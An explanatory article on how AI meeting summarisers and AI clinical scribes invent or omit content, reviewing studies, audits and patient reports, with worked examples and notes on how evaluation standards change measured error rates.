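| "Next meeting: 7 October." | Amira said "next month" | Form filled in without evidence |
| (none) | Chloe raised a worry about staff safety | Omission |

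Every wrong line is something minutes usually contain, so a colleague who missed the meeting would have no reason to doubt it. But the errors may not all come from learned priors overriding the evidence. A system could give Ben the union task because it confused two voices.

### What summarisers learn from their training examples

Some summarisers learned to add facts because the summaries they trained on contained facts missing from the source text. XSum, a widely used training collection, is made from BBC news articles, with each article's opening sentence used as the summary and the rest as the text to summarise. The opening sentence often gives a first name, a place or a date that the rest of the article never repeats, so training on these pairs rewards a model for guessing the missing detail. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues,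 2020) reports a study in which people compared summaries with 500 of these articles. They found unsupported content in about 77% of the reference summaries and more than 70% of the model-written ones.

The same mismatch can arise today when a meeting is too long for the model. Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on five collections of meetings and their human-written minutes. Each transcript and its minutes together had to fit within 16,384 tokens, so the researchers cut off the end of longer transcripts but kept the minutes whole. About a quarter of the European Parliament transcripts were too long and lost an average of 35% of their text. Training on those sessions taught the model to report outcomes from a part of the debate it never received.

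The model's minutes of the European Parliament were its least faithful. Sood and colleagues do not claim that cuts to the transcripts caused this. Their transcripts of academic meetings lost text more often, though less of it each time, and produced the most faithful minutes. If the cuts matter, the amount of text missing probably matters more than the number of transcripts affected.

Models sometimes learn the layout of minutes before they learn to fill it in from the source. When Sood and colleagues trained a separate version on 43 academic meetings, it reproduced the usual section headings and put nearly identical text under each one. GPT-4o, which they tested without such training, had a milder form of the problem, adding section headings, attendee blocks and closing formalities that the human minutes did not have. Its minutes for council meetings averaged 575 tokens, compared with 101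 for the human minutes. Most of this padding is harmless, but the model may invent names for an attendee block if the recording does not supply them.

### Names, numbers and details from outside the meeting

To assign a task to someone, a system must recognise a commitment, work out who made it and find that person's name. Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *OSynth* on 238 synthetic meetings with known participants and tasks. The researchers work for Otter.ai, which sells a meeting notetaker. They built one system from OpenAI's models and another from Google's Gemini models, and tested each with three different amounts of information.

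| Information given to the system | OpenAI: right person for the action item | Gemini: right person for the action item |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the meeting | 48.5% | 6.9% |
| Audio and the system's own notes on earlier meetings | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| All of that, plus voice samples, name lists, emails and slides | 69.0% | 63.0% |

The two columns are not comparable because Porada and colleagues gave the OpenAI system credit for partly correct names but required an exact match from Gemini. Many of the failures with audio alone are unsurprising, since people in meetings rarely state their full names. A system could leave the name blank in such cases, but in one example the OpenAI system assigned Devon Ashby's task to "Bevan". It wrote "Devin" when given its own earlier notes, and found the right name only when given the company's documents and voice samples. The earlier notes probably helped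 so little because they contained the same kinds of mistake.

Porada and colleagues caution that the exact figures from synthetic speech do not carry over to real recordings, but the pattern is still useful to anyone buying an AI notetaker. With information about who is in the room, a notetaker has much less to infer, yet even then both systems scored no more than 69%.

Adding the company's documents also corrected technical terms. The OpenAI system wrote "PAX eight" instead of "pacs.008", a type of bank payment message, when it had only the audio. The share of numbers and dates it captured rose from 68.0% to 88.3% when it also had the documents.

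But a summariser that is given company documents can also add things to the minutes that nobody said. When the Gemini system received such documents, an AI judge scored its summaries slightly lower for faithfulness. Porada and colleagues attribute the fall to the judge penalising helpful details from the documents. The penalty is reasonable if the minutes are to serve as evidence of what people discussed. If the summariser added a true warning about a supplier from an email, for example, an auditor would wrongly conclude that everyone at the meeting had heard it.

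### Suggestions, hedges and limited findings

Spoken decisions are often untidy, and "we could" may differ from "we will" by one unstressed word. Sood and colleagues gave their human checkers explicit rules for such cases. A line that records a decision is unsupported if the transcript contains only a proposal. "Exactly 25 euros" is unsupported if the speaker said "around 25 euros", but a vaguer version of a precise figure is acceptable. Added certainty counts as an error because it gives the reader information that the speaker did not.

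One remedy is to extract the facts before writing the summary. Kirstein and colleagues have a model list individual facts with the context needed to understand them, label each one as a decision, action item, insight or background, and score its importance. The system keeps about 40% of the facts and writes the summary from those alone. Its summaries scored 1 for hallucination on a scale where 5 is the worst, while those from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3 or 4. A language model did the scoring, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

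The method's instructions treat hedged remarks such as "Maybe we should..." as filler to discard. Keeping suggestions off the list prevents them from being misreported as decisions, but it also leaves them out of the minutes entirely. In the library example, the minutes would omit Amira's proposal, which was the main business of the meeting.

Summaries of research often omit the limits of the findings in a similar way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original papers and abstracts. The models often turned a past-tense result about the people in a study into a present-tense statement about people in general, for example by changing "the treatment was effective" to "the treatment is effective". The odds of finding an overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high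 in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Omitting the limits makes a sentence shorter, so the demand for brevity encourages the same error as the model's prior.

### How recent models score, fact by fact

To measure additions and omissions separately, researchers split a summary into short statements and check each one. They use two ratios:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{statements in the summary that the source supports}}{\text{all statements in the summary}}$$

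$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{key facts that the summary contains}}{\text{all key facts in the source}}$$

*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to 28 models and 1,800 conversations. The 300 meetings among them averaged eight speakers and included council sessions, company earnings calls and project discussions. The table gives the meeting results for eight of the models.

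| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.3% | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.7% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 53.9% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 92.6% | 39.3% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 36.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.9% | 34.2% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 96.9% | 19.2% |

On this test, models left out far more than they invented. All 28 scored above 92% for faithfulness on meetings, while their completeness scores ranged from 19.2% to 80.7%. Most were more faithful on meetings than on short everyday chats, where even GPT-5 scored only 93.1%. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so current ones may do better on both measures.

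Many summaries contain an error even when a model scores well per statement. The summaries in the study averaged about 22 statements. If errors are independent, a summary of that length has a 33% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement at GPT-5's error rate, and an 82% chance at GLM-Z1-9B's. Summaries of long meetings probably contain more statements, which would raise both figures. The score also gives a wrongly reported decision the same weight as a slip in a background detail.

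The completeness figures depend on who decides which facts are important. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro list the key facts, and people reviewed only those it rejected on a second look. The models being tested also had no target length, so a model that wrote more was more likely to include each fact. Even so, the differences between models are too large to ignore. Of about 20 key facts per meeting, GPT-5 missed about 4 and GLM-4-9B-Chat about 16.

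Models that write out their reasoning first were better at choosing content but no better at avoiding additions. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons this way, captured 53.9% of the key facts in meetings, compared with 34.2% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not. DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness was 0.9 points lower.

Sood and colleagues used the human minutes as the standard of importance, which is closer to how an organisation would judge a summariser. They counted how many of the facts in the human minutes the model captured, and also how many of the model's own statements matched something the minute-taker had thought worth recording. In the version that gave the five collections equal weight in training and used the most data, the averages were:

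- 74.2% of the model's statements had support in the transcript.
- 37.3% of the facts in the human minutes appeared in the model's.
- 47.2% of the model's statements matched something in the human minutes.

Even these figures are too high, because the AI judge accepted many statements that two human checkers both rejected. The low faithfulness score comes from a small model trained on imperfect pairs, and leading models should do much better. More training data of this kind made the model's output more complete but slightly less faithful. With a sixteenth of the data, the model captured only 27.6% of the human-recorded facts, but 76.5% of its statements had support.

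### What AutoMin can and cannot measure

AutoMin is a public contest in writing minutes automatically. In 2025 only one team entered the minuting task, with four small models trained to avoid names that did not match the source. Shinde and colleagues added GPT-4 as a baseline. Minutes were rated from 1 to 5 for how well they covered the main topics. GPT-4 scored 3.67 on project meetings and 4.78 on European Parliament sessions, and the team's best scores were 1.08 and 2.96.

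These scores are weak evidence. The organisers had no money for human scoring, so they used another run of GPT-4 to mark the minutes, and such judges tend to favour text from their own family of models. When the organisers compared the judge's marks with human marks from the 2023 contest, the correlation was 0.17 for coverage and 0.13 for relevance, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. A simple count of shared words reached a correlation of about 0.3 with the human marks. The judge scored coverage, relevance, fluency and grammar, none of which directly measured whether the minutes added anything.

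The organisers also discovered that 45 sets of European Parliament minutes had been paired with the wrong meetings by mistake. Nearly every measure gave these much lower scores, so the measures can detect minutes from a different meeting. Minutes with one false decision are much harder to detect, because they share almost all their words with correct minutes.

### When every line is true

Meeting minutes can score 100% for faithfulness and still mislead by leaving something out. A second version of the library meeting's minutes reads: "Ben reported about 40 visitors a night in a two-week trial at one branch. Amira suggested trying other branches in the autumn. Ben will circulate the figures. The team will return to this next month." Each sentence is accurate, but a manager reading them would conclude that nobody had raised a safety concern.

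A completeness score captures only part of the problem, because it counts every fact equally. Suppose the meeting had six key facts: the four in this minute, Chloe's worry, and the need to ask the union. The minute scores four out of six, or 67%. A version that kept Chloe's two points but dropped the circulation of the figures and the return date would score the same, although it would be far more useful to the manager. Kirstein and colleagues point out that how much each fact should count depends on the reader. A summariser without instructions has to rely on what summaries usually emphasise.

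Selection can also be biased against particular people. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* describes research led by Sam Rickman in which models summarised the same social care case notes with only the person's gender changed. In summaries by Google's Gemma, words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often for men, and similar needs in women were more likely to be missing or to sound less serious. A checker who compared one woman's summary with her notes might find no false sentence, since the difference shows up only across many pairs of summaries. It matters because councils use these records to decide who receives care, though LSE notes that it is unclear which models they use.

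### Evidence from social work and from a consumer product

Social workers in Britain now use AI tools that transcribe visits and draft case records from them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the charity CARE, says 85 local authorities use these tools, citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The main field evidence is the institute's own study, *Scribe and Prejudice*. The institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law.

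Many of the social workers welcomed the tools and reported saving time. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) writes for the institute that the tools could give them considerably more time with the people in their care. The study also found that inaccurate statements can enter official documents. CARE mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Such a warning is hard to ignore in a care record and can influence later decisions about a person who never mentioned suicidal thoughts.

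The interviews also suggest that human review varies. Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. Someone who trusts the draft has less reason to check it closely. Authorities may not notice the difference, since Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that the institute described their current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch".

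Interviews can show that such errors happen and how staff deal with them, but not how often they happen. The interviewees were also the people who write and manage the records. The people described in the records are better placed to notice false statements about themselves, if they see the records.

The best-documented failure of a summarising product is Apple's. In December 2024 its phones were combining several news notifications into one short line. One line, shown under the BBC's name, stated that a man accused of murder in New York had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported it. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news apps. The error was noticed quickly because millions of people could compare it with the published story, whereas a false line in a case record has few readers, most of whom have nothing to compare it with.

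### Compared with minutes written by people

Human minutes have faults too. A person who takes notes while joining in the discussion misses things, and may write up the meeting days later from memory. Some of the original minutes in AutoMin's project meetings were just the agenda with additions made during or after the meeting. An AI summariser works from the whole recording and does not get tired. GPT-5 captured four-fifths of the key facts, with 98% of its statements supported, and a hurried note-taker seems unlikely to do as well.

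However, none of the scoring studies above tested that directly. Sood and colleagues treat the human minutes as the standard, so a model is marked down for including a fact that the minute-taker forgot. Zhou and colleagues score only models. AutoMin lists the length of the human minutes but does not score them. In a fair comparison, people who know the meeting would score the human and AI minutes against the recording, without knowing which were which.

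A partial test is already possible with AutoMin's data, because several people independently wrote minutes for most of its project meetings, as many as 11 people in some cases. Scoring one person's minutes against another's would show how far people agree on what is worth recording. Without that baseline, there is no way to tell whether a 47% match with the human minute-taker is poor or about what a second person would achieve.

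Even if hurried human notes and AI summaries scored equally, they would fail differently. Hurried notes tend to have visible gaps, and their author was in the room and can answer questions about them. An AI summary is equally polished whether the discussion was clear or not. Participants can correct it while they still remember the meeting, for instance when they approve the minutes, but they are more likely to notice a false decision than a missing objection that somebody else raised.

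## Clinical notes written by AI scribes

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to check and sign. Usually only the clinician approves the note, whereas everyone at a meeting can object to its minutes. Later clinicians rely on the note when they prescribe or refer, so a wrong drug name or an invented allergy can affect treatment long after the visit.

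### From the conversation to the signed note

Suppose a patient phones her GP about an itchy rash. The line crackles as she gives her name. She describes red, raised patches on both arms, and the GP says that he would normally look at them but can't. He recommends Cetraben, a moisturising cream, and says he will order a blood test if the rash is still there in two weeks.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong | In the rash call |
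|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | The software records the conversation | Noise, masks or a bad line leave gaps | Nobody could make out the name |
| Transcript | A speech recogniser turns sound into words | Similar-sounding words, or words nobody said | "Cetraben" becomes "cetirizine", an antihistamine |
| Template | The software supplies headings | A heading calls for something the conversation lacks | "Examination" has nothing to go under it |
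| Draft | A language model writes under the headings | Invented details, plans reported as actions | The patches become an examination finding, and the GP has "ordered" the blood test |
| Signature | The clinician reads, edits and signs | Any remaining error enters the record | The GP signs |

The call is invented, but Fox, Markham and colleagues found all these kinds of error in notes from commercial scribes (*One note in three*, 2026).

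Transcription errors easily carry over into the note, because the model that drafts it usually works from the transcript alone. Consultations also contain long pauses while the clinician types or examines the patient, and speech recognisers like Whisper tend to insert words nobody said during such pauses.

### Why an empty heading gets filled

A model writing free text can leave out an examination that did not happen, but under the heading "Examination" it has to write something. Findings usually follow that heading, and clinicians who have not examined the patient tend to omit it. A model's training data therefore probably contains few notes that say "not examined" under the heading, much as speech collections contain few silences.

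Bayes' rule shows how much the examination heading can matter. Suppose 98% of the training notes with this heading report findings, so findings start out 49 times as probable as a blank. The transcript of a phone call is evidence against an examination, since nobody asks the patient to breathe in and the GP may say he can't look. If such a transcript is 20 times as probable without an examination as with one, the odds in favour of findings fall to 49 to 20, and the model still writes findings with a probability of 71%.

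If the template instead lets the model drop the heading, the relevant prior comes from all notes, including those without the heading. If half of them report an examination, the odds are 1 to 20 and the probability of invented findings falls to about 5%. These numbers are made up, but they show how the same model could invent an examination under one template and not under another.

Two of the three products that Fox and colleagues tested wrote up physical examinations after telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had a physical-examination section describing the rash. Most of the content of such sections came from what the patient had said, but the notes falsely presented it as a clinician's observations. Another note listed a temperature that the patient had taken at home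 among the measured vital signs and gave it as 13.7°C.

Doctors report the same error in everyday use. AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* describes a webinar held by Avant, a medical defence organisation, at which one doctor said a scribe had made up an entire neurological examination. Another scribe had recorded a prescription for an oral contraceptive as being for a male patient. These anecdotes cannot show how often such errors happen.

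The model's instructions also matter, and they can conflict. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompts used to have GPT-4 write notes. One prompt told the model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where information was missing and to leave out any section that the transcript did not cover, but also to always document whether the patient had drug allergies. If nobody mentioned allergies, the correct entry is that the status is unknown, but "no known allergies" is far more common in medical notes.

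That prompt produced fewer serious errors than an earlier one. Across 25 notes, hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment fell from 4 to 1, and equally serious omissions fell from 24 to 10. The researchers changed several instructions at once, so it is unclear which of them helped, and the drop in hallucinations could be due to chance.

### Three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations

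Fox and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations to see what they get wrong. Of these, 57 were recordings of real UK clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US visits, and 40 were written by the researchers, who put traps in 30 of them, such as details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received audio. Scribe A received a written transcript and produced two notes per consultation, one for each of two templates. The scribes produced 565 notes in total, most of them from August 2026.

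Claude Opus 5 then compared every note with its transcript twelve times, looking for one particular kind of error on eleven passes and for anything else on the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute these, with instructions to reject a candidate if they could find any defensible reason to. GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed, after which 618 candidates remained.

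At least one of the 618 findings appeared in 177 notes (31.3%; 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Many findings repeat a mistake described in another, and the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. Of the 617 findings they graded for severity, 476 could plausibly have changed treatment or affected safety.

None of the products had access to a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. A scribe connected to a record might have a higher error rate than that, because it could make new errors when the record and the conversation conflict.

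The traps do not explain the high rate, since errors appeared in 18.3% of the notes from consultations with traps and 43.4% of those from the recorded UK consultations. Error rates were 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for B and 42.3% for C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A worked from text and so could not make speech-recognition errors.

To check the result, a physician on the research team judged a mix of verified findings and rejected candidates without knowing which was which, and upheld 20 of the 21 verified findings. A clinician not otherwise involved in the study did the same with a different sample and upheld all 12 verified findings.

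These checks are weaker than they look, because the two clinicians also judged all 13 candidates rejected by the AI panel to be real errors. They turned down only one item out of 46. The panel may have been too strict, with nearly everything the clinicians saw being a real error, or clinicians may tend to agree when someone points to a possible mistake. Including some candidates known not to be errors would have helped to tell which.

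The researchers build commercial evaluation tools at Composo but used none of them in the study. They published their prompts and all 618 findings, but not the product names or the notes. Outsiders can therefore repeat the method on another scribe but can't recheck the figures for these three.

### Which of the errors follow the prior

Fox and colleagues grouped the errors by content. The last column below is an inference, based on their descriptions, about whether the model's expectations caused the errors.

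| Error | Findings | Products | Prior override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies or medicines wrong or missing | 111 | A, B, C | Some; the group also contains mishearings and omissions |
| Patient's name or sex invented | 93 | A, B, C | Mostly, since the conversation left them open |
| Stated diagnosis left out | 53 | A | No, this is an omission |
| "Yesterday" turned into a calendar date | 44 | B, C | No, the software worked it out from the day it ran |
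| Patient's account written up as an examination | 42 | B, C | Yes |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | A, B, C | Probably |
| Illness assigned to the wrong relative | 18 | C | No, this is wrong attribution |
| Withdrawn treatment recorded as given | 11 | A, B | Unclear |

Scribe A helps separate these causes because it received text, so the ten findings of invented identity in its notes cannot be mishearings. Several of those notes described a patient as female when nobody had stated the patient's sex. None of the 42 findings of invented examinations came from Scribe A, which suggests that a product's design can prevent them. That design may have a drawback, since all 53 dropped diagnoses came from Scribe A. In one case, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis.

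Wrong drug names, too, have more than one cause. One scribe wrote "cetirizine" for "Cetraben", replacing a name with a more familiar one that sounds similar, as in the worked example of the rare drug. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, for a patient who took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. Ibuprofen is the more expected drug in that context, so mishearing is the likelier cause. In a third note, the scribe replaced an inaudible patient's name with "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. A recogniser tuned to medical vocabulary might produce that from unclear sound, but a sensible prior about patients' names would not.

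The most dangerous example comes from a consultation about chest pain. The patient's answer to the question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Since there was no audible answer, the allergy entry must have come largely from the model's learned priors about such conversations.

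The error involving the withdrawn treatment fits none of the usual categories. A clinician proposed a thumb spica (a splint for the thumb), immediately withdrew the suggestion and chose a wrist brace. The note read "Thumb spica applied". The clinician had mentioned the spica, so the model did not invent it, and nobody had misheard. A prior may still have contributed, because patients usually get the treatments that clinicians name. All 11 findings come from this one consultation and probably represent two errors, one by each product, so they show only that the mistake can happen.

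### How the reviewer's instructions change the error rate

The study's most important result may be about measurement. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again with the same evidence and settings but a different instruction. In the first review, the model had to reject a candidate if rejecting it was at all defensible, while in the second it had to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the point was minor.

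| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model to break ties | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction raised the share of candidate errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Neither figure is the true error rate, because there is no independent standard for what counts as an error in a clinical note. Depending on the standard, one could honestly report that 72% of the same scribes' notes are free of errors or that 97% need correcting.

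Even when every product is judged by one standard, the comparison depends on how strict that standard is. Under the strict instruction, the share of candidates upheld differed between products by a factor of about 4.5. Under the looser one, it differed by a factor of 1.2, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. A buyer therefore needs to decide which errors matter before comparing products.

The standard also affects which kinds of error seem common. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of the scribe's alleged inventions but only 6.1% of its alleged omissions. A reviewer can check an alleged invention by searching the transcript, but must judge whether an omitted fact belonged in the note. Of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined, the panel had dismissed ten because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. That is reasonable if the doctor reads the whole note, but a doctor who checks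 only the allergy list will miss an allergy recorded under "History".

Omissions made up 23.1% of the verified errors, compared with 54% to 86% in four earlier sets of results that relied on human reviewers. The results are closer when omissions are counted per note. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, which they compare with 18% in Taylor, Jost and colleagues' *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026). In that pilot, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of their own. The agreement may be partly luck, since the two methods have little in common besides counting per note.

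### Ontario's test of 20 approved scribes

Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's procurement agency, gave little weight to accuracy when it approved 20 AI scribes for sale to health-care providers. The Auditor General of Ontario's report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), examined how the agency had tested them. Each vendor received the same two recordings of simulated consultations and sent back notes, which medical professionals assessed.

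All 20 approved scribes made at least one kind of error:

- Nine fabricated content. Some added blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and the invented findings included "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one that the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

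The fabricated content looks like prior override, because "No masses found" usually follows an examination heading and treatment plans commonly include blood tests. The drug errors are harder to interpret because every vendor used the same recordings, so one unclear drug name could account for all twelve. The figure therefore does not mean that 60% of scribes get drugs wrong in ordinary use.

Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy. Vendors needed 371 points overall, with no minimum for any single criterion, so one could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. Vendors also produced their notes unobserved. They had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes, but nothing stopped them from processing a recording several times and sending the best result. Their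 real performance could therefore have been worse than their test results.

Supply Ontario rejected the advice to give accuracy, security and bias more weight in future, arguing that the mandatory and technical criteria together already weighted them enough. The audit found that vendors met the first-stage requirements by attesting that they complied, which weakens that defence. The agency did agree to set minimum scores in future purchases, which would at least prevent a vendor from making up for inaccurate notes with points earned on other criteria. It also agreed to consider live demonstrations.

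Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, objects in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) that the tests assessed systems from 2024 and that better ones have appeared since. He adds that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the note. The age of the systems does limit what the audit can show about current products. But the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested in 2026 still wrote wrong drugs and invented findings, so newer models have not eliminated these errors. Falk's objection also does not answer the criticism of the scoring, which would have let an inaccurate product through whenever the tests were run.

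### Errors per sentence and errors per note

Asgari and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 1.47%, but this is a share of sentences, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of one note in three. They tried 18 ways of having GPT-4 write notes, each on 25 transcripts from the same UK collection that Fox and colleagues later used. Fifty doctors checked the notes, with two reviewing each note sentence by sentence and a senior clinician settling disagreements. The transcript did not support 191 of the 12,999 sentences, and 84 of those could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

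Much of the difference comes from measuring errors per sentence. The notes averaged 29 sentences. If errors were independent, a rate of 1.47% per sentence would put at least one unsupported sentence in 35% of notes and a serious one in 17%. But the errors were clustered, so both figures are lower in practice. One of the 18 methods produced 54 hallucinations in its 25 notes, compared with 9 for a simpler prompt. That method had the model list facts before writing the note, a step that seemed to help Kirstein and colleagues with meeting minutes.

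The notes left out 1,712 sentences from the conversations that doctors considered relevant. These omissions outnumbered the hallucinations, but 17% of them were serious, compared with 44% of the hallucinations. Invented content appeared most often in the plan, which sets out what colleagues and patients should do next. About 30% of the hallucinations were negations that contradicted what someone had said, so most of these cannot be explained as the model filling in something nobody had mentioned.

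The study covers only the writing stage, because GPT-4 worked from finished transcripts. It is also affiliated with a vendor. Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best methods make fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions in each human note. But different reviewers judged the two sets of notes, and the results of Fox and colleagues show how much the count can change when only the reviewers differ.

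### Compared with notes written by clinicians

A fair comparison needs the same reviewers to judge human and AI notes of the same consultations. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a study that did this, by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary-care visits, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in all five cases.

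The largest gap between clinicians and AI scribes was in a case of acute back pain, where clinicians scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes scored 20.3, according to The Hospitalist. That recording had heavy background noise. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the other recordings had accented speech, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. Conditions like these are common in clinics, so the test was reasonable, but the average gap would probably be smaller with clear sound.

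Clinicians also did better on accuracy in a study by the scribe vendor Suki. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from Suki's software with notes that specialists wrote from recordings of the same 97 visits. Fox and colleagues report that reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The vendor had no reason to exaggerate the gap. The 20% is surprising, and may mean that physicians add things they assume to be true or that the reviewers were strict. Either way, the 11-point difference is more informative than the two rates, because the reviewers applied the same standard to both sets of notes.

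In these two studies, clinicians wrote from a recording, perhaps with more time than a working day allows. A small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, instead used notes clinicians produced in their ordinary work.

| Quality, on a scale up to 5 | Clinicians' notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 3.94 | 4.56 |
| Organised | 3.89 | 4.67 |
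| Accurate | 4.83 | 4.67 |

Overall, the AI notes scored 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The results would make sense if busy clinicians write short notes that leave things out, while scribes write fuller ones with slightly more mistakes. For a routine visit, the fuller note may be the better record, but not if it adds an allergy the patient does not have.

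All of these comparisons use versions of one rating scale, the PDQI-9, and its reliability is doubtful. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency-department notes correlated at only 0.07. A gap as large as the one for back pain is unlikely to be noise in the ratings, but a gap of two or three points might be.

### What patients noticed

Healthwatch England, the statutory body that represents patients, began looking into scribes after people complained of errors in their records. Its *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to write in. Several of them had found mistakes that a health professional had missed. One patient, who worked in health care, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had to ask for a correction. Another patient,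 who had a communication disability, did not recognise the conversation described in the notes.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, gives further cases that Healthwatch collected:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the coating of the nerves. The scribe left out "null", and the patient learned of a condition that the test had ruled out.
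- A summary said that the doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name.
- A summary left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.

The Prozac entry is the clearest candidate for a prior overriding the evidence, because the doctor had said nothing about the drug. The loss of "null" from "null demyelination" might be another, since "null" is an unusual way to report a normal result and a model might drop an improbable word. But dropping one short word is also an ordinary transcription error, and nobody could tell which it was without the recording.

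These accounts cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because people who found a mistake had more reason to write in, and patients who never read their notes could not have noticed one. One person reported that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes. In the poll, 69% of people said they would feel more comfortable with a scribe if the professional clearly committed to checking its output.

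### Time saved and time spent checking

Clinicians have good reasons to want scribes. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed 1,003 UK GPs in August 2025 and found 141 who used one. Of these, 80% spent less time on documentation, 70% reported less mental effort and 55% rated the notes as better than their standard ones. However, 32% encountered errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. The 141 did not include GPs who had tried a scribe and given up, so the survey probably makes the tools look somewhat better than they are.

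An evaluation promoted by NHS England covered more than 17,000 patient encounters. *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) reports that clinicians spent 23.5% more time interacting directly with patients, appointments were 8.2% shorter, and each consultation took two to three minutes less. *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (MDLinx, 2026) describes the gains for US primary-care physicians as real but relatively modest.

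A GP who sees 25 people a day and saves two or three minutes on each saves 50 to 75 minutes in total. At the rate Fox and colleagues found, about eight of those 25 drafts would contain a verified error. Replaying one ten-minute consultation in full would use up the time saved on three to five patients, so in practice a clinician who wants to keep that time has to check each draft from memory.

Using a scribe may make a clinician's memory of the consultation less reliable. According to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*, some clinicians did not recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit. Hassey and Gooch worry that having a scribe write the note removes moments when a doctor thinks about the case. Neither source measures how often this happens. Signing the note soon after the consultation would help, because the clinician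 is most likely to remember what the patient said at that point.

The clusters of errors also show where a short check is most useful. Fox and colleagues advise clinicians to check closely the allergies and medicines, any examination the note describes, the patient's identity, the diagnosis they gave, and plans written as if already carried out. Checking the examination is easy after a telephone consultation, because any physical examination in the note should be removed unless the patient was examined on another occasion and the note makes that clear.

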